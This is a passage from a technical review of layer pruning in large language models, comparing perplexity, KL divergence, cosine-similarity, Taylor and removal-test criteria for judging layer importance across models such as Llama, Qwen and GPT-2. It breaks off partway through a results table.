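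Perplexity can also mislead about multiple-choice accuracy, because a model answers correctly whenever it gives the right option a higher probability than the others. Compression that lowers the probability of every option equally raises perplexity but does not change the answer. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was 0.77 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, but 0.20 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), ranking compressed models by perplexity on Wikipedia text gave the correct order for classifying financial text but not for answering numerical questions about it. Jo and colleagues argue that, for similar reasons, ranking layers by the rise in perplexity after removal is a poor guide to reasoning accuracy.

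### Why small internal changes can become large ones

He et al. studied where in the computation the deviation becomes large. They switched off each attention part and each MLP of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct one at a time and compared the residual stream just after that part with and without its contribution. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, to compare the vectors themselves, the scores (logits) that the unembedding matrix computes from them, and the probabilities that softmax computes from the logits.

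The vectors stayed very similar except at the first and last layers, and the logits were even more similar. But the probabilities often changed a great deal. For small changes, He and colleagues derive an approximation:

KL ≈ variance of the logit changes / (2T²)

The variance weights each token by its probability in the full model. T is the temperature, which divides the logits before softmax and is usually 1.

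For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 20, 19 and 10, and pruning changes them to 19, 20 and 10. The cosine similarity between the original and pruned logits is 0.999. Softmax turns the original logits into probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and almost 0, and pruning swaps the first two. The most likely token has therefore changed, and the cosine similarity between the probabilities is only 0.65. The KL divergence is 0.46, compared with 0.39 from the approximation.

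Part of this amplification comes from the use of cosine similarity. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit in the example would leave the probabilities unchanged, but it would raise the cosine similarity of the logits to 0.99998. A high similarity between logits is therefore weak evidence that a part is redundant. Some pruning methods still use it. For example, *Compressing LLMs with MoP* (2026) includes the angle between the two models' logits among its criteria for choosing what to remove, along with KL divergence and perplexity.

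The amplification matters more when a model writes text than when it picks an option. The table shows Mistral-7B's average scores in tests by He and colleagues.

| Task | Full model | 8 attention parts removed | 8 MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice benchmarks | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Five text-generation benchmarks | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| School math problems (one of the five generation tasks) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

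A multiple-choice question requires one prediction and a comparison of the probabilities of a few option letters. He et al. found that these probabilities were often low, and that pruning disturbed them less than those of the most likely tokens. When a model generates text, each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next, so an early error affects the tokens that follow. When they compared a pruned Qwen model with the original, the outputs were much more similar at the first generated token than at later ones.

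Measures that use teacher forcing leave out this accumulation, because both models read the same earlier tokens at every step. A low KL divergence measured this way can therefore understate the harm to generated text. He and colleagues removed eight parts at once, so the Mistral results don't show how much it understates the harm from one missing layer.

### Replacing one layer with another, or exchanging two

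Garcia uses KL divergence for two tests that never shorten the model. The replacement test copies layer j's weights over layer i's, so the model runs layer j's weights twice and loses layer i's. The interchange test swaps the two sets of weights, so every layer still runs once but two of them run at the wrong depth. The other layers keep their weights in both tests. Each distance is an average over a set of prompts:

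replacement distance(i, j) = the larger of KL(full ‖ j copied over i) and KL(full ‖ i copied over j)

interchange distance(i, j) = KL(full ‖ i and j exchanged)

KL(full ‖ …) measures how far the altered model's predictions diverge from the full model's. A low replacement distance suggests that one layer can perform the other's function, while a low interchange distance suggests only that their order doesn't matter much.

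Garcia measured the replacement distance for all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million weights, on 100 prompts of 128 tokens. The distance was below 0.05 nats for 18 pairs and below 0.10 for 98. Nine of the ten closest pairs were within layers 4 to 8 (counting from 0), and the closest was layers 4 and 5, at 0.036. The distance between layers 0 and 1 was 2.60. The results for the last layer are unclear because Garcia states both that every pair involving it exceeds 2.0 and that 22 of the 23 adjacent pairs are below 0.10. These statements conflict because layers 0 and 1 are already the one exception among the adjacent pairs, so the last two layers would have to be below 0.10.

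Layers that can replace each other don't have similar weights. When Garcia replaced layers 4 and 5 with the average of their weights, the KL divergence was 1.85, about 51 times their replacement distance.

Deleting similar layers also did not harm the model much less than deleting other layers. Removing layer 5 raised the model's perplexity by 5.1%, and removing layer 15, which was in none of the ten closest pairs, raised it by 5.4%.

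The replacement and interchange tests gave similar distances on GPT-2 Medium but not on Qwen3-8B. Garcia tested 102 pairs of Qwen3-8B layers, each no more than three layers apart. Eighteen pairs had an interchange distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. In Llama-3.1-8B, both distances were low for most of the 31 adjacent pairs.

Garcia then used each test to choose layers to delete. The table gives the resulting rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the rise after deleting layers at random.

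| Model and layers deleted | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 1 layer | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 3 layers | 10.2% | 48.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 5 layers | 45.4% | 116.5% | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 layer | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 layers | 40.3% | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 layers | 85.0% | 84.7% | 142.1% |

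In Qwen3-8B, the interchange test pointed to layers in the middle, starting with layer 17, and the replacement test pointed to later ones, starting with layer 32. The replacement test did worse than random choice. The interchange figures for three and five layers come from a version in which all the deleted layers came from one region of similar layers. When Garcia spread the deletions out, the rise for three layers was 15.3%, only slightly better than random.

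In Llama-3.1-8B the two tests tied, although the interchange test selected layers 24 to 26 and the replacement test selected layers 9 to 11. With three layers removed, both were barely better than random choice. SLEB, which rescores the remaining layers after each deletion, did better, with a rise of 28.3%.

It is also uncertain whether the distances predict how much deleting a layer harms the model. On Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation with the harm from deleting one layer of the pair was 0.784 for replacement and 0.624 for interchange, even though replacement chose worse layers to delete. Garcia evaluated those deletions on only ten samples. On GPT-2 Medium, the correlation for replacement was −0.229. Garcia reads this as support for the test, but as the correlation is defined, a negative value means that deleting a layer from a closer pair did slightly more harm.

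Garcia recommends running both tests before deleting layers. The tests help show whether layers do similar work, but a direct removal test is a safer basis for deletion because it measures the planned change.

### Choosing the text and the sample size

All these measures are averages over a sample of text, so a different sample can change the ranking. Garcia recomputed the replacement distances for the 23 pairs of adjacent layers in GPT-2 Medium on 500 passages from WikiText-2 and compared the ranking with those from smaller subsets. The rank correlation with the 500-passage ranking was 0.949 for 20 passages and 0.993 for 100.

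The kind of text had more effect on the top of the ranking. The closest pair was layers 1 and 2 on WikiText-2, but layers 4 and 5 on the mixed prompts of the main experiment, which included code, dialogue and poetry. Testing only on encyclopedia text might make the early layers seem more alike than they are on other material.

Garcia also compared the effects of deleting 24 sets of layers from Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia text and film reviews. The sets ranked almost identically by rise in perplexity on both, with a correlation of 0.985. The increases on Wikipedia text ranged from a few percent to several hundred percent, and such large differences are easy to rank, so the correlation is less impressive than it seems.

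Absolute values are less stable than rankings. When Garcia used 2.5 times as many prompts for Qwen3-8B and made each twice as long, the lowest interchange distance rose from 0.018 to 0.056. With a fixed cutoff such as 0.05, the same pair could therefore count as similar in one experiment and not in another.

A few hundred samples may be enough to separate important layers from unimportant ones. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) scored the layers of LLaMA-3-8B on web text, instructions, math and code. The scores from about 500 samples were close to those from 3,000, and the sets of relevant and irrelevant layers stayed the same. Even if adding samples of one kind of text doesn't change the scores much, they may differ between kinds, and the choice of text also affects what a pruning method removes.

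The confidence intervals that Garcia gives for the ten closest pairs of GPT-2 layers are hard to interpret. For layers 4 and 5, the larger of the two directions' average KL divergences is 0.036, and the average of both directions is 0.00101. KL divergence is never negative, so the larger value can be at most twice the average, but here it is about 36 times the average. The narrow intervals apply to the smaller figure, so they do little to show how much the figure Garcia used for ranking depends on the sample.

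Rounding errors can also change how layers rank, especially layers whose removal barely affects the output. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examines the KL function in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. With 16-bit numbers, the function gave negative values for 30.2% of tokens on one lightly compressed copy of a Qwen model and underestimated the average divergence by 19%. When the researchers used it to rank the model's 28 layers, it put some pairs in the wrong order.

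Top-1 agreement has a similar problem, because 16-bit rounding can give the two leading tokens the same score. Felicio found such ties at 0.15% to 6.21% of positions, depending on the model and text, and they accounted for most of the flip rate when the disturbance was smallest. Felicio removed the ties by recomputing the final scores with 32-bit numbers.

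## Similarity scores and other cheap estimates of layer importance

A removal test requires running the model again for every layer. Testing 32 layers on 1,000 texts takes 32,000 forward passes, and a method that rescores the remaining layers after each deletion repeats most of that work. Many pruning methods avoid this work by estimating each layer's importance from the full model, without deleting anything. The most common estimate is based on the residual update. If a layer barely changes the vector it receives, skipping it should do little harm.

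### The cosine score and Block Influence

The cosine score compares the direction of the residual stream before and after a layer:

score(l) = 1 − average of [x(l) · x(l+1)] / [‖x(l)‖ × ‖x(l+1)‖]

The fraction is the cosine similarity, ‖x‖ is the length of a vector x, and the average covers all tokens in the calibration data. A layer that leaves the direction unchanged scores 0. One forward pass through a text produces the vectors for every layer, so T texts take T passes regardless of the number of layers.

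*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) named this score Block Influence and based a pruning method on it. The method runs the full model on unlabelled text from books, then deletes the layers with the lowest scores. Deleting 9 of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B lowered its average over 13 benchmarks from 47.8 to 41.2. Its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for writing summaries fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a copy of the model with weights stored in fewer bits, deleting 9 layers left MMLU at about 43 but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8.

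Most scores are small, so ranking layers often depends on small differences between them. In *FoldGPT* (2024), for example, most middle layers had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which means a score below 0.1.

Using the score to estimate importance assumes that all directions in the residual stream matter equally and that a small change stays small in later layers. The score also doesn't measure changes in length. Suppose the stream is (10, 0). A layer that adds (0, 1) scores 0.005, while a layer that adds (10, 0) doubles the stream's length and scores exactly 0. The doubling still affects the model because later layers normalize their input, so they add vectors of the same size as before, which are now half as large relative to the stream.

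Men and colleagues also give a reason why scores tend to fall with depth that doesn't depend on what the layers have learned. In a model with random weights, normalization keeps each layer's contribution at about the same length while the stream grows. If the embedding and every contribution had length 1, and each contribution were at right angles to the stream, layer 0 would score 0.29, layer 9 0.047 and layer 29 0.016.

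A low score deep in a model is therefore partly a product of the architecture. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* that the attention parts of randomly initialized models already look redundant. Those parts have learned nothing, so training can't have caused their apparent redundancy.

### Taylor estimates

A Taylor estimate uses the loss instead of the residual stream. Ma and colleagues start from the change in loss when a set of weights W becomes zero:

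loss(W) − loss(0) ≈ g · W − ½ W · H · W

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Earlier methods usually dropped the first term because training drives the gradient close to zero on the training data. Ma and colleagues kept it because their 10 calibration samples did not come from the training set. They considered the full Hessian impractical because its size grows with the square of the number of weights.

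Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Shortened LLaMA*, turned the first term into a score for a whole layer by adding up the estimates for its weights:

Taylor score(l) = sum over all weights w in layer l of |slope of the loss at w × w|

A model with a single weight shows how the Taylor estimate can be too low. Suppose the loss is (w − 2.5)² and w is 2. Setting the weight to zero raises the loss from 0.25 to 6.25, an increase of 6. The slope at 2 is −1, so the Taylor estimate is |−1 × 2| = 2. If training had brought the weight to exactly 2.5, the slope and the estimate would both be 0, but removing the weight would still raise the loss by 6.25.

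The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weights go from their present values to zero, and that the effects of separate weights add up. Both assumptions are doubtful for a layer of LLaMA-7B, because removing it sets roughly 200 million weights to zero at once.

Scoring every layer takes one forward and one backward pass per text. The backward pass needs memory for a gradient as large as the model, according to *TriSP* (2026). LoRAPrune avoids storing that gradient by computing the scores from the gradients of the small LoRA adapters, so it could prune a model with 65 billion weights on one GPU. *MoreauPruner* (2024) reports that gradient scores are sensitive to small changes in the weights, so pruning may remove different parts from two nearly identical copies of a model.

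Taylor scores also tend to put early layers among the least important. Kim and colleagues found that removing those layers did severe damage, so they protected the first four and last two layers by hand. When Garcia left the early layers of Qwen3-8B unprotected, the Taylor ranking selected layers 1 and 2 for removal, and removing them raised perplexity by 423%.

With the protected layers excluded, the method became competitive. Kim and colleagues pruned 20% of LLaMA-7B and then fine-tuned it to recover lost performance. Choosing layers by Taylor score gave an average accuracy of 63.5 and a perplexity of 20.2, while choosing them by the rise in perplexity after removal gave 61.9 and 17.7 (lower perplexity is better). The Taylor score produced the more accurate model even though it estimates the loss.

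### Why an essential layer can have a score near zero

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that a layer with an arbitrarily low cosine score can be essential to a model. For any set of distinct texts with correct labels and any positive number ε, one can construct a transformer that labels every text correctly and has a middle layer whose score is ε, the lowest in the model. Without that layer, the transformer labels every text incorrectly.

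Three layers and three coordinates are enough to show the idea of the proof. The model answers A if the first coordinate of the final vector is larger than the second, and B otherwise. The correct answer is A.

| Step | Full model | Layer 1 removed | Layer's cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 0 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
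| Layer 1 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | Skipped | 0.00005 |
| Layer 2 adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.99 |
| Answer | A | B | |

Layer 0 makes a huge change to a coordinate that never affects the answer. Layer 1 makes a tiny change, which layer 2 amplifies a hundredfold. Increasing this amplification factor pushes layer 1's score as close to zero as one likes.

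The theorem is an existence proof about a hand-built network in which attention does nothing. It shows that a layer's cosine score can't guarantee how much harm removing the layer will do, but it doesn't show how often trained models behave this way. Both conditions the proof relies on are plausible in real models. A task such as answering science questions probably leaves many directions of the stream unused, and later layers do transform what they receive. Softmax can also amplify small changes at the end of the network, as the previous section described.

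### How well the score predicts damage in trained models

To see how often this happens, Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from three open models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets, including web text, code, math instructions and multiple-choice benchmarks. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important and would have dominated the comparison.

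If the cosine score were a perfect predictor, its correlation with the change in accuracy would be −1, since a higher score should mean a larger fall. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A straight-line fit on the score therefore accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in the change in accuracy (the squares of the correlations).

The cosine score failed most clearly on layer 16 of OLMo. The layer's score was very low, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets and reduced the model to guessing on the harder ARC science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to later layers amplifying the change. They infer this from the mismatch between the score and the accuracy loss, and did not trace the change through those layers.

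They also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. That figure is less serious than it sounds, because an error of one place counts as wrong and a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. By their stricter definition of a substantial error, the rate was 53.6%.

Some of the mismatch may arise because the two scores covered different tokens. On web text, code and instructions, the cosine score was an average over all tokens, but accuracy counted only the last token of each text. A layer that matters mainly for other tokens would look more important by the cosine score than by accuracy.

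### Scoring a layer by the accuracy lost without it

Hinostroza and colleagues propose replacing the estimate with a removal test that uses the task itself. With r as the accuracy of random guessing, their score is

relevance(l) = 1 − max(accuracy without l − r, 0) / max(full accuracy − r, 0)

If the full model scores 80%, guessing scores 25% and the model without the layer scores 58%, the layer's relevance is 1 − 33/55 = 0.4. A layer whose removal doesn't change the model's score has relevance 0, and one whose removal brings the model down to guessing has relevance 1. A negative value means the model improves without the layer. The relevance has no meaning if the full model does no better than guessing.

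Measured this way, a layer's importance depended heavily on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on math instructions and about 1% on code. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on math instructions and lowered it by about 6% on code. The cosine scores looked nearly the same on every dataset. Some of the extra variation in accuracy is probably noise, since accuracy on a limited number of questions fluctuates more than an average over many thousands of tokens. But noise is unlikely to explain differences as large as 41% against 1%.

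They then used several criteria to remove 25% of LLaMA-3-8B, without healing. Each method deleted the lowest-ranked layer, rescored the rest and repeated. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, on which the full model scored 69.99. N is the number of layers and T is the number of calibration texts. The times are averages over four calibration sets.

| Criterion | Passes per scoring round | Time to prune | Calibrated on each task | Calibrated on a mix of the eight tasks | Calibrated on web text (C4) |
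|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removal | N × T forward | 4.6 hours | 67.49 | 65.04 | 50.23 |
| Cosine score | T forward | 9 minutes | 59.54 | 60.10 | 59.69 |
| Output divergence after removal | (N + 1) × T forward | 4.8 hours | 57.42 | 55.40 | 57.58 |
| Perplexity after removal | N × T forward | 4.6 hours | 54.88 | 47.06 | 52.69 |
| Taylor score | T forward, T backward | 10.4 hours | 52.39 | 56.06 | 56.19 |

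When the calibration data came from the task itself, choosing layers by accuracy beat the cosine score by 8 points. More than half of that gap came from BoolQ and MMLU, where the difference was 18 to 19 points. The accuracy criterion had an advantage because it used answers from the same benchmark's training set, while the cosine score used no answers. That advantage is fair when the pruned model's task is known in advance, but not when pruning a general-purpose model.

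Based on its number of passes, the Taylor method should be much faster than any removal test, but it was the slowest method. Hinostroza and colleagues don't explain why. The cause may be their implementation or the memory that gradients need.

Results with the new score also suggest that reasoning needs fewer layers than earlier work indicated. Gromov and colleagues, who chose layers by a related measure of angle, found that accuracy on HellaSwag began to fall as soon as they pruned. Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers by accuracy and removed 22% of them from LLaMA-3-8B. The pruned model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, compared with 79% for the full model.

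### Limits of the accuracy score

The accuracy criterion loses its advantage when calibrated on the wrong data. With C4, a large collection of web text, it was the worst of the five and the cosine score was the best. One reason may be that each text contributed a single right-or-wrong prediction, for its last token, which is a coarse signal and has little to do with answering exam questions.

Some benchmarks are better than others for choosing which layers to prune when the model will be used on different tasks. Pruning on the easier ARC questions gave an average of 63.18 across all eight tasks, and did slightly better on the harder ARC questions than pruning on those questions did. Pruning on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, gave 56.34. The average over all eight choices of calibration benchmark is 60.3, about the same as with the cosine score. The accuracy criterion therefore improves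 on the cosine score only when the calibration data resemble the intended use, and it takes 32 times as much computation.

The procedure is also greedy. It deletes the least relevant layer at each step and never restores one, so it can miss a combination whose removal would do less harm. A later section covers searching over sets of layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues deleted eight layers of Mistral, accuracy on math instructions was 0.22 if they chose all eight from one round of scores and 0.44 if they rescored after each deletion. The harm from deleting a layer depends on which other layers remain, so a single ranking of the full model can't capture it. Cosine scores changed little between rounds, because deleting a layer can only alter the vectors that come after it.

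Computing time becomes a serious obstacle for larger models. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of LLaMA-3-70B would take 1.1 to 8.5 days on two high-end graphics processors, depending on the length of the calibration texts.

### What healing does to the differences

Hinostroza and colleagues also healed their pruned models, using up to ten passes through each benchmark's training set. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight benchmarks, calculated from their results. The figures for random selection are averages over five selections of layers.

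| Layers chosen by | 25% removed | 25% removed, healed | 50% removed | 50% removed, healed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removal | 67.5 | 73.2 | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| Cosine score | 59.5 | 72.6 | 34.8 | 53.6 |
| Random selection | 37.5 | 62.7 | 29.6 | 46.9 |

At 25%, healing nearly erased the difference between the accuracy criterion and the cosine score. Random selection regained 25 points but remained about 10 points behind the other two, though Hinostroza and colleagues also call it competitive after healing. Its largest deficit was on MMLU, where it scored 34.6 against 58.8 for the cosine score. At 50%, the accuracy criterion still led the cosine score by 7 points and random selection by 14. At 75%, all three were close to guessing.

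At 25%, the healed models pruned by accuracy and by cosine score both averaged above the full model's 69.99, which shows that healing taught them the benchmarks as well as repairing damage. Hinostroza and colleagues also used the test set to pick the best of the ten passes, so the healed scores are somewhat too high. They did this for every method, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores.

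### Different criteria choose different layers

Importance scores that take little compute often disagree about which layers are unimportant, which removes one possible reason to trust them. In *Layer as Puzzle Pieces*, Wang, Shen and colleagues compared the scores that several pruning methods assign to the layers of LLaMA-2-7B. The scores differed markedly, and the methods consistently agreed only on a few very early or very late layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that every layer contributes something meaningful. The disagreement alone doesn't establish this, because the scores could also disagree if some layers were redundant and most of the scores were poor at finding them.

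The best criterion also changes with the model. *SHIFT-LLM* (Bahri, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed 25% of the layers from four models, using six criteria. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks before any correction or healing.

| Criterion | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 59.87 | 65.54 | 71.03 | 66.80 |
| Block Influence | 45.78 | 52.06 | 57.18 | 55.05 |
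| Taylor score | 45.93 | 51.19 | 43.30 | 56.66 |
| Perplexity after removal | 45.73 | 35.89 | 61.17 | 55.34 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 47.44 | 40.72 | 37.81 | 34.86 |
| Size of squared weights | 43.76 | 43.83 | 36.00 | 35.10 |
| Deepest layers first | 43.71 | 49.25 | 43.33 | 53.47 |

The best method differed for each model. Block Influence was best on only one, but it was never more than 4 points behind the top method. Perplexity after removal was best on Llama but 16 points behind on Qwen1.5-7B, so when many layers are removed at once, testing the removal of single layers is not necessarily a better guide than a score that takes less compute.

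Garcia's results for Block Influence are much worse. On Qwen3-8B, Block Influence and the interchange test both selected layer 17 as the single layer to delete. But deleting five layers chosen by Block Influence raised perplexity by 260%, compared with 46% for SLEB. A rerun gave 138% for Block Influence, still three times SLEB's increase. On Llama-3.1-8B, Block Influence selected layers 2, 3 and 5, and deleting them raised perplexity by 490%, compared with 40% for three random layers.

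These Llama results are hard to reconcile with other work. Men and colleagues found that redundancy lay mainly in the middle and later layers. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* reports that removing 7 of the same Llama model's 32 layers with ShortGPT gave an average accuracy of 57.10, almost equal to the 57.21 of the paper's own new method. Differences in calibration text, numerical precision or implementation could explain why Garcia's version selected early layers. Two implementations of the same formula can apparently select very different layers to remove.

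Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another similarity measure, has the same weakness. It compares two layers' outputs over a set of samples and equals 1 when both layers produce the same pattern of similarity between samples. In *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) found high CKA between neighboring middle layers of four Llama and Vicuna models, and low CKA at the ends. They point out that neighboring outputs will be similar whenever a layer adds little compared with the stream it receives, so CKA can't show whether that small addition is essential. On Qwen3-8B, Garcia found that choosing one layer by CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 6.6% for a random choice.

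### When a cheap score is good enough

The choice of criterion matters least when pruning is light. In *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026), three criteria performed about equally on BERT-base, LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B at low compression but diverged as pruning became more aggressive. With healing, the choice matters little even at higher compression, and at 25% the cosine score gives almost the same result as the accuracy criterion in a thirty-second of the time. The cosine score is also safer when the pruned model's eventual use is unknown, because its results barely depend on the calibration data.

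Attention parts may be an especially good target for removal. He and colleagues found that removing half of the attention parts of LLaMA-3-70B reduced performance by only 1.8% and increased speed by 43.4%. Removing MLPs caused catastrophic damage. However, multiple-choice scores can miss losses in written output, as the near-zero summarization score of the pruned Llama-2-7B showed.

A score that takes little compute can't by itself support a claim about what a particular layer does, or justify deleting it from a model that won't be healed afterward. It can still help choose which layers to test. Running a removal test only on the lowest-scoring layers would have shown that layer 16 of OLMo was important before anyone deleted it. This approach would miss a layer that changes the stream a great deal in directions the task never uses, because that layer would have a high score and not be tested.

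## What removal tests find across the depth of a model

With LoRAShear, Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA was most sensitive near its first and last layers, but they mapped only one model. Since 2025, other researchers have run removal tests on models with roughly 0.1 billion to 72 billion weights. Removing the first layer badly degrades nearly all of these models. The maps differ on which later layers matter least, and some show peaks in sensitivity in the middle layers.

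### A loose U shape

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Redundancy Pruning*, removed a share of the weights from one layer at a time in several models, leaving the other layers whole, and measured the rise in perplexity on WikiText-2. The rise loosely follows a U shape across depth, large at both ends and declining steadily through the middle layers.

The table gives the rise in perplexity for the least and most sensitive layers in each of four models. Gao and colleagues either zeroed individual weights scattered through the layer or removed whole structures. In both cases they chose what to remove with Wanda, a score that multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the inputs it receives.

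| Model | Scattered weights, 60% | Scattered weights, 80% | Whole structures, 60% | Whole structures, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.01 to 0.20 | 0.09 to 1.34 | 0.24 to 680 | 0.22 to 21,000 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.66 | 0.13 to 1,500 | 0.13 to 33,000 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.02 to 0.48 | 0.11 to 1.93 | 0.17 to 190 | 0.16 to 440 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.51 to 1.32 | 0.52 to 32,000 | 0.51 to 20.6 | 0.48 to 2,800 |

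Gao and colleagues conclude that the map becomes less uniform as they remove more weights. In LLaMA-2-7B, the gap between the highest and lowest values grew from 0.19 to 1.25 as the share of scattered weights removed rose from 60% to 80%. The ratio between them fell from about 20 to 15, so the curve mainly got taller. Differences between layers hardly matter with light pruning. When they removed 20% of the whole model's weights, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.59 with the same share taken from every layer, and to 5.58 with the share adjusted for each layer.

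They also found that finer-grained pruning does less damage. Zeroing 60% of the individual weights in one layer of LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity by at most 0.20, but removing 60% as whole structures raised it by up to 680. OPT-6.7B is an exception at 80%, where zeroing scattered weights harmed the worst layer more than removing whole structures. The lowest rise for OPT is about 0.5 in every column. Because it stays about the same however much they remove, it may come from a mismatch in the baseline rather than from pruning.

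The U shape also appeared in Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. When Gao and colleagues zeroed the smallest 80% of the weights in one layer, perplexity rose by between 0.16 and 3.79 in Mixtral and between 0.15 and 16.00 in LLaMA-2-7B, depending on the layer. The U shape was less pronounced in LLaVA-7B, which also takes images as input.

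The ranking of the layers depends partly on how one chooses the weights to remove. Gao and colleagues compared Wanda with a criterion based on weight size alone. The two criteria ranked layers in opposite orders around 10% of the time for LLaMA-2-13B and between 21% and 23% of the time for three smaller models.

Accuracy and perplexity give different curves. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on seven question-answering benchmarks after Gao and colleagues pruned one layer with Wanda.

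| Pruned layer | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Layer 2 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 12.79 |
| Layer 10 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Last layer | 2.15 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Four layers can't show the whole curve, but the left side of the U is missing in both LLaMA-2 models, where the first layer is the least sensitive of the four. In OPT, layer 2 is by far the most sensitive, and pruning it lowered the score on HellaSwag alone by 27 points. Pruning layer 2 by weight size instead lowered scores by an average of only 3.6 points, slightly less than the 3.9 for the last layer.

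### Deleting the whole first layer

The first layer can tolerate partial pruning and still be essential as a whole. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, deleted layers one at a time from models with two different normalization designs. Most current language models normalize the vector before each attention part and each MLP but leave the residual stream itself unnormalized. Chen and Wei's design, KEEL, also normalizes the stream after each addition, as the original transformer did:

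x(l+1) = normalize(α × x(l) + f(normalize(x(l))))

The constant α gives the incoming stream more weight than the new contribution. Chen and Wei set it to the total number of attention parts and MLPs in the model, which kept training stable in very deep networks.

Researchers trained a KEEL model and a conventional one on the same 250 billion tokens, then measured how much perplexity on C4 web text rose after each deletion. They ran the same test on two open models with 80 layers each, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The damage followed the same broad pattern in all four models. Deleting the first layer pushed perplexity above 10,000, which made the model unusable. Beyond that layer, the damage grew with depth.

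Deleting shallow layers harmed the model with KEEL normalization more than the one with conventional normalization, so Chen and Wei conclude that the KEEL model has less redundancy in those layers. Their two models aren't directly comparable with the 80-layer models, because Chen and Wei normally count an attention part and an MLP as separate layers.

The first layer also matters most in some much smaller models. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), researchers disabled each of the 12 attention parts and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 Small on prompts that required recalling a fact. The first layer's MLP ranked as most important whether they zeroed its output, replaced it with an average, or swapped in its output from a matched prompt, so its high rank is not just a result of the unfamiliar input that zeroing creates.

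More of a model can look essential when a removal test measures one specific ability than when it measures performance on general text. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) tested how well GPT-2 Small kept the different meanings of an ambiguous word apart. Zeroing any one layer in the first half of the model almost eliminated the separation, and the effect fell steeply from layer 6 onward. But when Garcia deleted layer 5, 13 or 15 of GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on general text rose by only 5.1% to 6.5%. The two models differ in size, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

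### Are deep layers easy to remove?

Chen and Wei found that damage grows with depth, which seems to contradict earlier work. Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy held up when they removed many deeper layers, and Men and colleagues found redundancy mainly in the middle and later layers. Part of the disagreement arises because both earlier groups relied heavily on multiple-choice benchmarks, while Chen and Wei measured perplexity.

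*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) tests several methods of removing 25% of a Llama model's layers. Two methods that removed blocks of deep layers kept accuracy on WinoGrande, the pronoun test, at 71.1% and 69.7%. Another method searched for the layers that mattered least to perplexity on Wikipedia text. It removed layers in the middle, and accuracy fell to 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

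*Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* shows the same trade-off. The table compares the paper's method, LoRP, with Shortened LLaMA, the method of Kim and colleagues, after each removed seven layers without healing. LoRP chooses layers by the similarity of their input vectors, whereas Shortened LLaMA tests the effect of removing each layer. Perplexity is averaged over three texts and accuracy over nine benchmarks.

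| Model | Method | Layers removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | None | 8.5 | 67.8 |
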